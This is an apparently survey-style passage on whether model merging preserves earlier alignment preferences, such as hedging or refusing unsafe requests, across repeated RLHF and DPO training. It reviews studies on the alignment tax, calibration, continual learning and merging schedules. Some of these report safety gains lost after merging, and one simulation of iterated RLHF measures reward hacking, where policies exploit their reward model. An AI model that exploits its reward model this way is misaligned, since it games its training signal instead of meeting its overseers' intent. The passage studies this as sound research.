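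In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues studied the alignment tax, which is the loss of existing abilities when a model learns human preferences. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, to follow instructions. They then trained it to be helpful and harmless by repeatedly sampling several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily declined. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined too.

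The researchers compared plain weight averaging with early stopping, penalties for changing the weights, LoRA, and distillation, which trains the new policy to match the old one's outputs. Every method that recovered abilities also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others across a range of settings.

They also tried replay, using up to four times as much pretraining data as preference data. It did worse than averaging on two of the three groups of benchmarks, probably because even this sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The result may not apply to replaying a single preference dataset, since a much smaller sample could cover most of what the model learned from it.

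Lin and colleagues noticed that averaging different layers led to different trade-offs. Averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Their explanation is that lower layers represent features useful for many tasks, such as word meanings, and that the two models learn somewhat different sets of these features. The average can draw on both sets, which makes it less dependent on any one feature. This benefit should be greatest where the old and new tasks use the same features.

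Their method, heterogeneous model averaging, therefore divides the network into K parts and gives each its own coefficient:

θ_merged,i = (1 − α_i)θ_before,i + α_iθ_after,i

The method searches for the coefficients α_1 to α_K that give the highest reward without increasing the overall alignment tax. This consistently improved the trade-off between reward and alignment tax. The result also held on the larger Mistral-7B model, where GPT-4 and an open preference model judged the answers.

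These experiments measured how well averaging recovered abilities. The only preferences involved were the new ones, and the falling reward shows that averaging weakened them. To recover hedging this way, a developer would have to include a direct measure of it in the search, because a search guided only by general benchmarks would not favor weights that preserve it.

### Accuracy, calibration and safety

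Preference training can make a model overconfident even when its accuracy barely changes. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* with expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident in a set of answers and gets 60% of them right, the gap is 0.3.

All seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models examined were less well calibrated after their developers' full post-training, including instruction tuning, than after pretraining alone. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8% and calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53.

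The researchers then merged each pair of models. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B, and λ is the post-trained model's share of the merge. IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions, such as a minimum number of words. ToxiGen tests for toxicity, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
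| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.5, the merged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either original and had recovered about half of the lost calibration. Hu and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from merging and that the best λ on knowledge tests was usually between 0.4 and 0.5. SLERP, linear averaging and a version of TIES gave similar curves. Raising λ above 1 severely harmed performance, and at λ = 2 the IFEval score fell to 10.3%.

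Merging did much more damage to behaviour that post-training had taught. At λ = 0.5, it removed half of the improvement in instruction following and almost all of the improvement on ToxiGen. Restoring 10% of the pretrained weights left instruction following nearly intact but removed about two thirds of the gain in safety. The researchers suggest λ = 0.5 as a default that works well across benchmarks, but it doesn't work well for these two behaviours.

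Qwen2.5-7B lost even more. Its ToxiGen score was 60.3 after pretraining and 82.8 after post-training, but only 58.1 at λ = 0.9. In Hu and colleagues' results, every merged Qwen model scored between 57.8 and 59.3, slightly below the pretrained model, even though they argue that no merged model is less safe than the pretrained one, which anyone can already download. They advise developers to test any merged model thoroughly for safety before using it.

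ToxiGen does not isolate the effect of learning a preference from pairs, since post-training also included imitation of good answers. But it is closer to measuring a norm than an accuracy test is, and its scores changed abruptly. Gemma's score stayed flat up to λ = 0.5, and most of the gain came in the last tenth of the path. If hedging responded to merging in the same way, a merged policy would have to stay very close to the model that hedges, so it could adopt little of the new preference. An update from one small preference dataset may behave more smoothly, because it moves the weights much less than full post-training.

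*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from merges of separately trained adapters, such as LoRA adapters. A capability survived if the other models in the merge shared it; otherwise it was the first to weaken. Testing one model for safety therefore does not show that a merge containing it will be safe.

### Evidence that the trade-off remains

General benchmarks can miss changes in how a model behaves by default. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) separately tests what a model can do, what it does without special instructions, and how reliably it follows a required format or procedure. The default behaviours include refusing unsafe requests, answering at length and hedging. The researchers trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on legal or medical data and measured how each changed.

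Supervised fine-tuning greatly changed default behaviour. On legal data, it reduced verbosity by 39.3% in the Gemma models and 35.8% in the Llama models. DPO caused much less forgetting, averaging 2.7% compared with 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning under matched training conditions. Applying DPO after fine-tuning recovered some of the lost behaviour. DPO alone still weakened some norms, and the Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%.

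To test whether merging reduces forgetting, Thede and colleagues used TIES to merge medium-sized models fine-tuned on legal data with the original models, keeping only a tenth of the entries in each task vector. Giving the original model a larger share reduced forgetting but also reduced the improvement on legal tasks. Varying the size of LoRA's added matrices produced the same trade-off. The researchers conclude that neither method can separate new learning from forgetting, and that developers need methods aimed at particular capabilities.

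This is consistent with the finding that averaging gives a better trade-off than other methods. Lin and colleagues also saw the reward fall as abilities returned. A developer can accept a small loss on the new task to recover much of what the model forgot, and still be unable to keep everything. CapTrack's main merging results average forgetting across all its capabilities, so they would not show whether hedging recovered more or less than the average.

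In other settings, merging has improved old and new abilities together. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) compared methods for teaching new tasks to a post-trained model, using nine learning rates. Without merging, neither supervised fine-tuning nor self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, produced a model that was better overall than the original. Merging at its best settings did produce one. The researchers also varied which earlier checkpoint they merged, using OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The gains on old and new tasks show that learning new abilities does not always weaken old ones, but they do not settle what happens when a new preference displaces an old one.

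### Merging in released models

Several developers now routinely merge a model with its predecessor as part of training, mostly when they teach it a language or a professional field. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026) averaged Qwen3-8B equally with ThaiLLM-8B, a model from the same family that had continued pretraining on 63 billion tokens of Thai text. ThaiLLM-8B had no instruction training, and the merge was meant to make up for that.

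Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026), in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, adapted Qwen3 models to Wolof, a language spoken mainly in Senegal. After supervised fine-tuning, they tried a range of coefficients and chose 40% of the original model and 60% of the adapted one. They also added a DPO stage, with about 234,000 preference pairs on general assistant behaviour, and then merged the original, fine-tuned and DPO models in equal thirds. This second merge is equivalent to

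θ_original + ⅔τ_SFT + ⅓τ_DPO

where τ_SFT is the update from supervised fine-tuning and τ_DPO the later update from preference training. Equal shares of the three models therefore keep two thirds of the Wolof training but only one third of the preference training. This may be a sensible choice for preserving the original model's skills, but it treats the newest preferences as the most expendable. The researchers report that preference training and merging helped larger models more than smaller ones.

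Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a model retains an earlier norm. *Thomson* describes their family of models for legal, tax and journalistic work. They started with open Qwen models and first changed how these handle contested political topics, using a targeted edit to the weights followed by DPO. They then continued pretraining on professional text and used a merging step to protect the model's general abilities. Finally, they ran further rounds of DPO and reinforcement learning, partly to repair damage that the merge had not undone.

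| Model | Political neutrality, large | Political neutrality, small |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| After the change in values | 85.3 | 91.5 |
| Final Thomson model | 97.3 | 98.5 |

The norm taught in the first stage was stronger after the later training. The merge may have contributed if it brought back weights from just before the continued pretraining, when the model already had the new values. But the later DPO and reinforcement learning could also have restored or strengthened those values. Those stages probably affected other safety behaviour. In the large model, the score for resisting adversarial prompts fell from 95.9 to 78.8 after the change in values and was back at 93.4 in the final model. Comparing neutrality scores immediately before and after the merge would show how much of the norm the averaging itself preserved.

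## What happens to the oldest preferences when merging is repeated?

Every new merge can dilute what earlier merges preserved, and the oldest preferences go through the most merges. How much of them survives depends on where each training run starts, what the model learns from later datasets and how often the developer merges. Most of the evidence comes from continual learning, the study of models that learn a series of tasks. These experiments measure performance on tasks such as mathematics or image classification, not norms. Two methods merge preference-trained policies repeatedly, but their published results do not show how much of the oldest preference remains.

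### Three schedules for five datasets

Suppose the developer in the hedging example collects five preference datasets over several years, A to E, and only A teaches hedging. Let θ_0 be the supervised model from before A. Three simple schedules lead to very different results:

- **Uniform average:** train a separate model on each dataset, always starting from θ_0, and average all five equally.
- **Moving average:** start with the model trained on A. After each later dataset, replace the current average M with 0.7M + 0.3θ_new.
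- **Chained merging:** start each training run from the last merge, and keep 0.3 of the update that it produces.

WARP's repeated rounds also chain merges with this coefficient, but they all use one reward model. The table shows how much of each dataset's update remains in the final model if the moving average, like the uniform one, combines models trained from θ_0.

| Dataset | Uniform average | Moving average | Chained merging |
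|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.103 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0.300 |
| D | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.300 |
| E (newest) | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The moving average starts as A's full model, so B has the smallest share rather than A. Both shares shrink with each new dataset. After ten datasets, A's share is 0.040 and B's is 0.017, compared with 0.100 each in a uniform average.

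The numbers change if each model in the moving average starts from its predecessor instead of θ_0. The model trained on E then already contains the four earlier updates. The average includes A's update in full, B's at 0.76, C's at 0.66, D's at 0.51 and E's at 0.30. Even with A's update included in full, the later updates may contain changes that reverse the oldest norm.

Chained merging uses the same formula as the moving average, but merges each model with its own starting point. *Train with Perturbation, Infer after Merging* (Qiu, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that this scales down only the newest update, so A's update stays in the sum at 0.3. Later training can still undo it. If each of the four later runs removed hedging completely, every merge would keep 70% of what was left, and the final strength would be 0.072. If all five datasets taught hedging, it would reach 0.83. A developer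 could also start the chain from the model trained on A, leaving hedging at a strength between 0.24 and 1.

Qiu and colleagues calculate a new merging coefficient, λ, at every stage. They approximate each task's loss as a quadratic function around its best weights and choose the λ that adds least to the total loss. This requires storing a Fisher estimate and weights for every earlier task, although LoRA reduces the space these take. If the curvature is the same in every direction and for every task, the best λ for dataset number t is 1/t, which reproduces the uniform average. A fixed coefficient of 0.3 therefore gives the newest dataset more than an equal share from the fourth dataset on.

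### A share of the weights is not a share of the behaviour

Suppose the model hedged 27% of the time before training on A and 88% afterwards, and no later dataset affects hedging. If the log-odds change in proportion to the weights, the final model hedges 40% of the time with the uniform average, 43% with the moving average and 48% with chained merging. If the model always gives its most likely answer, none of the three schedules produces any hedging, because an unhedged diagnosis is slightly more likely in each case.

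Experiments can show greater losses. Hess and colleagues trained image classifiers on images containing a coloured square or a patch of noise, and found that merging preserved almost nothing from a model with a small share in the average. When they merged models trained in parallel and gave the noise model a share of 0.2, accuracy on images with the noise patch was 60.1%, the same as the other model scored alone without ever having seen the patch.

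Chained merging would have done little better. With sequential training and a 0.3 share for the noise model in the merge, accuracy on images with the patch was 61.8%, compared with 99.3% for the noise model alone. The small gain may not come from the patch, since accuracy on images without it also rose by about one point. An update can therefore stay in the weights indefinitely at a share of 0.3 without the model showing the behaviour.

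The result also depends on what the other model has learned. In *Soup to Go*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on mathematics, which raised its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 0% to 38%. They then trained it on either law, which cut the score to 0%, or programming, which cut it to 1%. Averaging each final model equally with the mathematics model brought the score back to 33% after programming, but only to 4.8% after law.

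### Merging during training

Kleiman and colleagues propose merging several times within each training run. Their method, Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging, saves the model from the previous task as θ_old and starts training on the new task. At regular intervals it replaces the current weights with an equal average:

θ ← ½θ_old + ½θ

Training then continues from the average, with a last merge at the end. The result becomes θ_old for the next task, so the method is a form of chained merging with extra merges during training.

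The table shows what happened when Pythia learned law after mathematics. CaseHOLD is a legal benchmark. The last column gives the distance between the final weights and those of the mathematics model.

| Training on law | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Law (CaseHOLD) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 19% | 0 |
| Sequential training | 0% | 76% | 91 |
| One equal merge at the end | 4.8% | 74% | 46 |
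| One merge at the end, 75% mathematics model | 27% | 42% | 23 |
| Two equal merges | 13% | 69% | 35 |
| Four equal merges | 31% | 67% | 24 |
| Ten equal merges | 36% | 59% | 11 |
| Replay, with 10% mathematics data | 33% | 72% | 82 |

More frequent merging preserved more mathematics, and its benefit went beyond giving the old model a larger share. Four equal merges and a single merge with 75% of the mathematics model ended at almost the same distance from that model and kept similar amounts of mathematics, but the model merged four times scored 25 points higher on law. This is probably because training resumes after each merge except the last, so the model can relearn law starting from weights that still retain the mathematics, whereas a single merge at the end can only produce a point on the line between the two models' weights.

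Replay did slightly better than four merges on both tests and moved the weights more than three times as far. A model's weights can evidently change a lot without the model forgetting, if it also trains on old examples. With Llama 2 7B, four merges brought the mathematics score to 46%, close to replay's 49%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, four merges reached 35%, compared with 41% for replay with 5% old data and 51% with 10%.

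Frequent merging resembles an older remedy for forgetting, a penalty on the distance from the old weights. With a penalty of ½μ‖θ − θ_old‖² and a learning rate η, one training step is

θ ← (1 − ημ)θ + ημθ_old − η∇L

If we instead take an ordinary step with learning rate α and then merge with coefficient λ, we get

θ ← λθ + (1 − λ)θ_old − λα∇L

The two steps are identical when 1 − λ = ημ and λα = η. The penalty requires the old weights in memory at every step, while occasional merging requires them only at each merge. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to each weight according to its Fisher information, corresponds in the same approximate way to a Fisher-weighted merge.

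Kleiman and colleagues compared these methods on a small network that learned to recognise even digits and then odd ones. With well-chosen settings, merging gave a better trade-off than the plain penalty, which in turn did better than elastic weight consolidation.

Merging too early can interfere with learning. On two sequences of 20 image tasks, merging once shortly before the end of each task and again at the end worked best, because the model needed most of the training steps to learn each task.

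### The oldest task is not always the one that fades

Kleiman and colleagues also trained Pythia on three subjects in a row. When the order was mathematics, law, programming, with four merges in each of the two later stages, the final model scored 39% on mathematics, the first subject learned, which was as high as after the first stage. Its law score fell from 67% to 57%. It scored only 5.5% on programming, compared with 15% for a model trained on programming alone.

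Results differed when the order was mathematics, programming, law. With two merges during the law stage, the mathematics score fell from 35% to 5.4%. Four merges gave results comparable to replay. Mathematics was the oldest ability in both orders, so the subject trained last mattered more than the ability's age. The same could be true of norms. A later dataset about brevity might erase hedging, while ten later datasets about programming style might not affect it.

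### Merging when forgetting begins

A developer who keeps some old data can use it to decide when to merge. *AIMMerging* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracks two signals during training. The learning signal is how fast the weights are changing, and the method merges more often when this rises and less often when it falls. The forgetting signal is the loss on stored examples from earlier tasks. If this loss exceeds a threshold three times before the next planned merge, the method merges immediately.

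Each merge combines two updates. The first, τ_new, is everything the model has learned since the last merge. To get the second, τ_past, the method trains the current model briefly on the stored old examples. The new weights are

θ ← θ_last merge + α_1τ_new + α_2τ_past

The two coefficients add up to one, and α_2 grows with the number of times the forgetting signal has fired.

Feng and colleagues are unusual in reporting what happened to the first task. After T5-large was trained on a sequence of 15 language tasks, its performance on the first had dropped by 4% with adaptive merging, 10% with merging at fixed intervals and 32% with replay without merging. Averaged over all tasks, the final scores were 77.9% with adaptive merging, 77.8% with fixed intervals, 70.9% with replay and 81.8% with joint training. The averages for the two merging methods are almost the same, so they don't show that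 adaptive merging preserved the first task better.

Both signals contributed. On another set of 15 tasks, the average loss on earlier tasks was 2.2 points with both signals, 3.4 without the learning signal and 3.9 without the forgetting signal. In a preliminary test, extra merges while the model was learning quickly reduced forgetting, but extra merges after learning had slowed slightly increased it.

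The method depends on replay, so it stores 2% of each task's training data. For hedging, that would mean keeping a few medical pairs from A. The developer could then merge as soon as the loss on those pairs began to rise, even if the average loss over all old data still looked acceptable.

### Keeping the largest change to each weight

Averaging shrinks a change that appears in only one model. MagMax, a method by Marczak and colleagues, avoids this by keeping only the largest change to each weight, in either direction. It trains one model on all the tasks in sequence, saves a copy after each task, and subtracts the original pretrained weights from each copy to get a task vector. If three task vectors change a weight by 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1, the merged vector changes it by −0.5.

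This rule favours the end of the sequence. *Tunable MAGMAX* (Hiroshima, Uchida and Shirakawa, 2026) cites Marczak and colleagues' finding that the last task vector supplied more than 40% of the merged entries. Because training was sequential, the last task vector also contains whatever survived from earlier stages, so this figure does not mean that 40% of the model's behaviour comes from the last task.

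Hiroshima and colleagues let the developer set how many entries each task vector supplies. In one setting, each task vector supplies twice as many as the next, so with five tasks the first supplies 52% and the last 3%. This gave higher accuracy on the first task than MagMax, and the reverse setting gave equal or higher accuracy on the last task. A task's share of the weights therefore does affect behaviour, though not proportionally.

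These were image-classification tasks, and merging had a small effect overall. On mixtures of categories drawn from a sequence of 20 tasks, MagMax and the unmerged sequential model both averaged 77%. The tunable version reached 81% when it was given the categories the test images came from. A developer who knows which norms matter in a given product could adjust a merge similarly, but would have to measure each norm to see whether the adjustment had worked.

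### Where to start and what to release

Every schedule sets which weights to train from next and which weights to give to users. In *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) tested these two decisions separately. They trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a sequence of 20 tasks built from 41 datasets. Each training run could start from the original model, the latest trained model or a moving average. For release, they compared the latest model, a moving average and a merge of all the models so far.

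Training every model from the original and merging them all at the end, as in the uniform average, worked poorly. No merging technique tested this way matched a single model trained sequentially with replay. The choice of which model to start training from and which to release mattered most. More elaborate techniques, such as TIES and MagMax, improved little on simple weighted averaging, especially over long sequences. Merging over time helped more with larger models and more computation, and could then outperform joint training on all tasks.

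The researchers measured average accuracy on the 41 training datasets and on 22 others that the model never trained on. These averages show how well the model learns and how much general ability it keeps, but not whether it did worse on the first dataset than on the tenth. The model also had access to general pretraining data throughout, which may have protected its older abilities.

In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned language models on text from a single year or month, then subtracted the original weights to get "time vectors". Vectors from neighbouring periods were more alike than those from distant ones. Interpolating between two vectors produced models that did better on text from the years in between, without further training.

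The experiments, which measured performance on text from different periods, suggest that some gradual changes in language correspond to gradual changes in the weights. They did not involve preference pairs, but a preference that shifts slowly, such as how formal an answer should be, might behave the same way. Interpolating between later models would not recover a norm that only dataset A taught, because that norm doesn't lie between two later datasets.

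### LifeAlign: adding preference updates without overwriting old ones

LifeAlign, the method by Li and colleagues introduced earlier, applies chained merging to preference training, but uses different coefficients for different parts of an update. It also changes the training loss. If r is the margin that DPO assigns to a pair, the loss is

loss = −(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r)

The squared factor reduces the influence of pairs the policy already gets right. A pair with a margin of +2 counts for 1.4% of its ordinary DPO loss, while one with a margin of −2 counts for 78%. Training therefore concentrates on new pairs and old ones the policy has begun to forget.

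The edit described earlier changes the LoRA update after each dataset. It uses singular value decomposition to keep the components that account for 90% of the update's squared size. It halves the part that lies along the directions of earlier updates and keeps the part perpendicular to all of them in full.

Suppose training on A moved the weights by 1 in one direction, and training on B moves them by −0.8 in that direction and by 0.6 in a new one. Without the merge, only 0.2 of A's change would remain. LifeAlign halves the −0.8, so 0.6 of A's change remains, and it keeps all of B's movement in the new direction. It would also halve a change of +0.8 that reinforced A, because the rule detects overlap with earlier updates whether or not the updates conflict.

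Li and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately on the six-dataset sequence. The table shows the average score a language model gave the answers and how much scores on earlier tasks had changed by the end.

| Method | Average final score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with replay | 49.1% | −7.0 |
| With the new loss only | 51.8% | −4.5 |
| With the merge only | 55.6% | 0.0 |
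| With both (LifeAlign) | 57.4% | +1.3 |
| Joint training | 57.0% | not applicable |

The merge contributed more than the new loss, and the full method matched joint training. Four other continual learning methods, including elastic weight consolidation, scored between 45% and 49%. A fifth, L2P, forgot nothing but scored only 34.0%, so low forgetting can mean that a model has learned little. LifeAlign worked best when it halved the overlapping part.

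LifeAlign also outperformed replay when the datasets were in reverse order, but the margin varied between models. It scored 60.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 57.3% for replay, and 60.1% on Mistral-7B, compared with 59.4%.

These are the closest results to repeated merging of norms, but they are averages over all the datasets and do not isolate the oldest. Some norms also return later in the sequence. The third and fifth datasets both teach harmlessness, so a good final score on the third may partly reflect relearning. Only A teaches hedging, so the model would not relearn it from later datasets.

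LifeAlign's replay could also stop protecting the oldest norm first. After each dataset, the method adds 20% of the new pairs to a fixed-size store, and it deletes the oldest pairs when the store is full. In a long enough sequence, it would delete every pair about hedging, and only the merge would then protect that norm. Reserving part of the store for each dataset would be a simple improvement. It would help most if the reserved pairs included strongly held preferences, since Bhandari and colleagues found that these can weaken the most under sequential DPO.

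### TPMM-DPO: learning how much weight each past policy gets

The schedules so far fix the coefficients in advance or compute them by a rule. TPMM-DPO also merges past policies into the next reference policy, but it learns the coefficients from preference pairs. After each round of DPO, Fu and Xue freeze the policies and train only the coefficients, so that the merged policy makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. An extra loss term favors spreading the weight over several policies. The merged policy is used only as a reference, and the final model is the policy from the last round.

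In ordinary repeated DPO, where the previous policy serves as the reference, the win rate against the supervised model rose from 56.8% in the first round to 61.5% in the second, then fell to 59.7% in the third. With a simple average of past policies as the reference, the third-round win rate was 63.7%. Weighting the policies by learned coefficients raised it to 68.4%, compared with 65.9% for rDPO, a version of DPO that corrects for wrong labels.

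The extra term keeps the coefficients from concentrating on one policy. But when the term was too strong, the coefficients became nearly equal and the win rate fell to 64.8%.

Fu and Xue also varied the share of labels they reversed. The table shows win rates after the third round.

| Reversed labels | Ordinary repeated DPO | TPMM-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
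| 30% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

The merged reference helped even when all the labels were correct, so resistance to noise cannot fully explain the benefit. The merged reference may also have kept the policy from optimising too far in one direction. At 50% noise, the labels carry no information, and neither method did better than the supervised model.

These experiments had no earlier norm that merging could erase. In a sequence from A to E, the learned coefficients could work against the oldest norm. For example, if the current pairs concern only brevity, the loss favours the policies that write the shortest answers, whether or not they hedge. Only the term that spreads weight across the policies would keep the one trained on A in the merge.

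A developer could correct this by including some pairs from A when learning the coefficients. This would take little work, since there is only one coefficient per policy. But the merge would still act only as a reference, so it could protect the hedge only if the training prompts included medical questions.

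## When does merging preserve earlier preferences better than retraining?

Merging has its clearest advantage when the earlier preference data is gone, because joint retraining and replay both need that data. When the data still exists, the results are mixed. In the experiment closest to repeated preference training, a reward model retrained on all the data clearly beat an average of reward models from different rounds. Merging did better in several comparisons where one model had to combine different objectives, but training on those objectives mostly happened in parallel, so the model had no earlier preferences to forget.

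### Four rounds of RLHF with the same judge

Developers often repeat RLHF because the policy drifts away from the answers the reward model learned from. They collect preferences on the policy's new answers, train a new reward model and train the policy again. After four rounds they have four preference datasets and four reward models, and must decide how to use the old ones.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the options in a simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for studying RLHF. A gold reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for human judges and chose the better answer in each pair. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these choices, and the policy then trained against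 it for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every method, and used the gold model to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. As in the WARM experiments, a falling gold score indicated reward hacking.

| Decision in each round | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Data for the new reward model | the latest round only; all rounds together; a sample from every round, with the total kept constant |
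| Reward for the policy | the latest reward model; the mean or minimum of all the models' scores; an average of their weights |
| Starting point for the policy | the supervised model; the latest policy; a point between the latest policy and its own start |

Training the reward model on all rounds together gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Ensembling or weight-averaging the four reward models worked about as well as using the latest one alone, even though the four together had learned from all the data.

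This result does not contradict WARM, which averages models trained on the same pairs. As Wolf and colleagues point out, each reward model here learned from answers by a different policy. Their reward models also started with a randomly initialised head, whereas WARM's models share a trained one. That may have made averaging less effective.

The amount of data explains much of the gap. In the fourth round, the reward model trained on everything had 4,000 pairs, while each model in the average was trained on 1,000. Training on the constant-size sample, which also covered all four rounds, worked only slightly better than training on the latest data alone, so having more pairs evidently helped more than including the earlier rounds.

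The gold model's preferences never changed, so a pair from round one was still correct in round four. The experiment therefore tests how well reward models score new kinds of answers, not whether they retain earlier preferences. If the judges' preferences had changed between rounds, some old pairs would have contradicted the new ones, and adding them could have made the reward model worse by the judges' current standard.

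The size of the reward models also mattered. With 160 million parameters, prediction ensembles came close to retraining on all the data by the fourth round. The mean and the minimum of the scores both improved a great deal. A developer with large reward models may therefore lose little by keeping the old models and discarding their data. The researchers do not report a similar improvement for weight averaging.

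Starting each round from a merged policy, as in the third stage of WARP, was also less reliable than restarting from the supervised model. Policies with an interpolated start improved steadily but did not catch up with those that restarted every round. Interpolation could not repair a run that had badly exploited its reward model. A merge with an earlier checkpoint keeps part of everything the policy has learned, including ways to exploit the reward model. Continuing from the latest policy performed worst, with a mean gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

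### Merging models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

The strongest result for merging comes from Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by whether the judges had assessed helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination. They trained one model per group with DPO, each from the same instruction-tuned model, and merged these models using 12 existing methods. For comparison, they trained single models on the combined data, choosing the mix by fixed ratios, by scores from a reward model, or with Hummer, a method that measures how far preference datasets conflict.

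The objectives conflicted somewhat. On Mistral-7B, training for harmlessness lowered the honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0, and training for honesty lowered the harmlessness score from 76.4 to 72.4.

Yang and colleagues also developed a merging method of their own, RESM. It splits each layer's task vector into directions ranked by strength, using singular value decomposition. It then adjusts the directions from different models to be perpendicular to one another, so that they interfere less, and discards the weakest. In layers where most weights barely changed, it keeps more directions. Finally, it scales each model's contribution to a layer by

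α_i = (sum of unusually large changes in model i) / (the same sum over all models)

A change counts as unusually large if it is more than three standard deviations above the average for its row of weights. If the sums of these changes are 3 for one model and 1 for another, the models' shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The formula is meant to filter out noise from unreliable preference labels. Like TIES, it could weaken a norm that training taught through many small changes.

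The paper compares methods by their average percentage change in the three qualities relative to the original model. On this measure, RESM scored higher than the best data mix by 4.8 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.8 on Mistral-7B, which the paper's headline figure gives as a gain of 2–5% over data mixing.

| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe answers | Borderline prompts answered | Combined gain |
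|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Llama | Best data mix (Hummer) | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Llama | Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| Llama | RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |
| Mistral | Original | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | – |
| Mistral | Best data mix (Hummer) | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| Mistral | Plain average | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 0.0% |
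| Mistral | RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.4% |

Merging did not generally beat data mixing. On each model, only three of the 12 existing merging methods had a higher combined gain than the best data mix, and only one, which RESM builds on, did so on both models. Plain averaging had a lower combined gain than the best mix on both.

Most of the gain on Llama comes from fewer needless refusals. The harmlessness score combines a test of whether answers are safe with a test of whether the model answers prompts that sound dangerous but are not. RESM greatly reduced needless refusals, but its answers to dangerous prompts were slightly less safe than the original model's, while data mixing made them slightly safer. If the earlier norm is to refuse dangerous requests, data mixing preserved it better. On Mistral, RESM improved the results of both tests more than data mixing did, although honesty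 fell a little.

### A sequential test that includes an earlier norm

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the models with DPO in three stages: on helpfulness and honesty, then on helpfulness and harmlessness, and finally on helpfulness alone. The judges for the last two stages had not assessed honesty, so the honesty score shows how much of that earlier preference the models retained. The score is the share of answers to 500 questions in which GPT-4 found no hallucination. The merges used the original instruction-tuned model as their base, not an intermediate checkpoint.

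| Model | Llama: honesty | Llama: combined gain | Mistral: honesty | Mistral: combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5 | – | 62.2 | – |
| After stage 1 (includes honesty) | 56.0 | 5.7% | 61.3 | −0.2% |
| After stage 2 | 52.2 | 13.0% | 56.4 | −1.1% |
| After stage 3 | 53.2 | 12.2% | 57.4 | 0.4% |
| Plain average | 53.2 | 9.7% | 59.2 | 0.5% |
| RESM | 54.5 | 14.6% | 59.2 | 2.8% |

On Llama, the first stage raised honesty by 2.5 points, and the later stages erased the gain. RESM kept 1.0 point of that gain (40%), while the plain average kept none. On Mistral, the first stage did not improve honesty, but the later stages reduced it by almost four points. Both merges recovered a little under half of that loss.

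These differences are small. The 1.3 points between RESM and the final Llama model amount to six or seven answers out of 500. The results suggest that merging can retain some of an earlier norm that sequential training loses. But the researchers compared the merges only with sequential training, so the results don't show whether merging does better than joint retraining.

### Safety in several languages

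In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) asked whether merging could make a multilingual model safer without making it less useful. They trained Aya 23, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on data in six languages. They trained one version only on general data and another only on safety data, then merged the two. The baseline was a single model trained on a mix with 15% safety data.

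The table shows the DPO results. GPT-4 judged whether answers were harmful and whether answers to general prompts were better than the original Aya model's.

| Training data or merging method | Reduction in harmful answers | General prompts: wins against original |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% safety data | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 68.2% | 75.0% |
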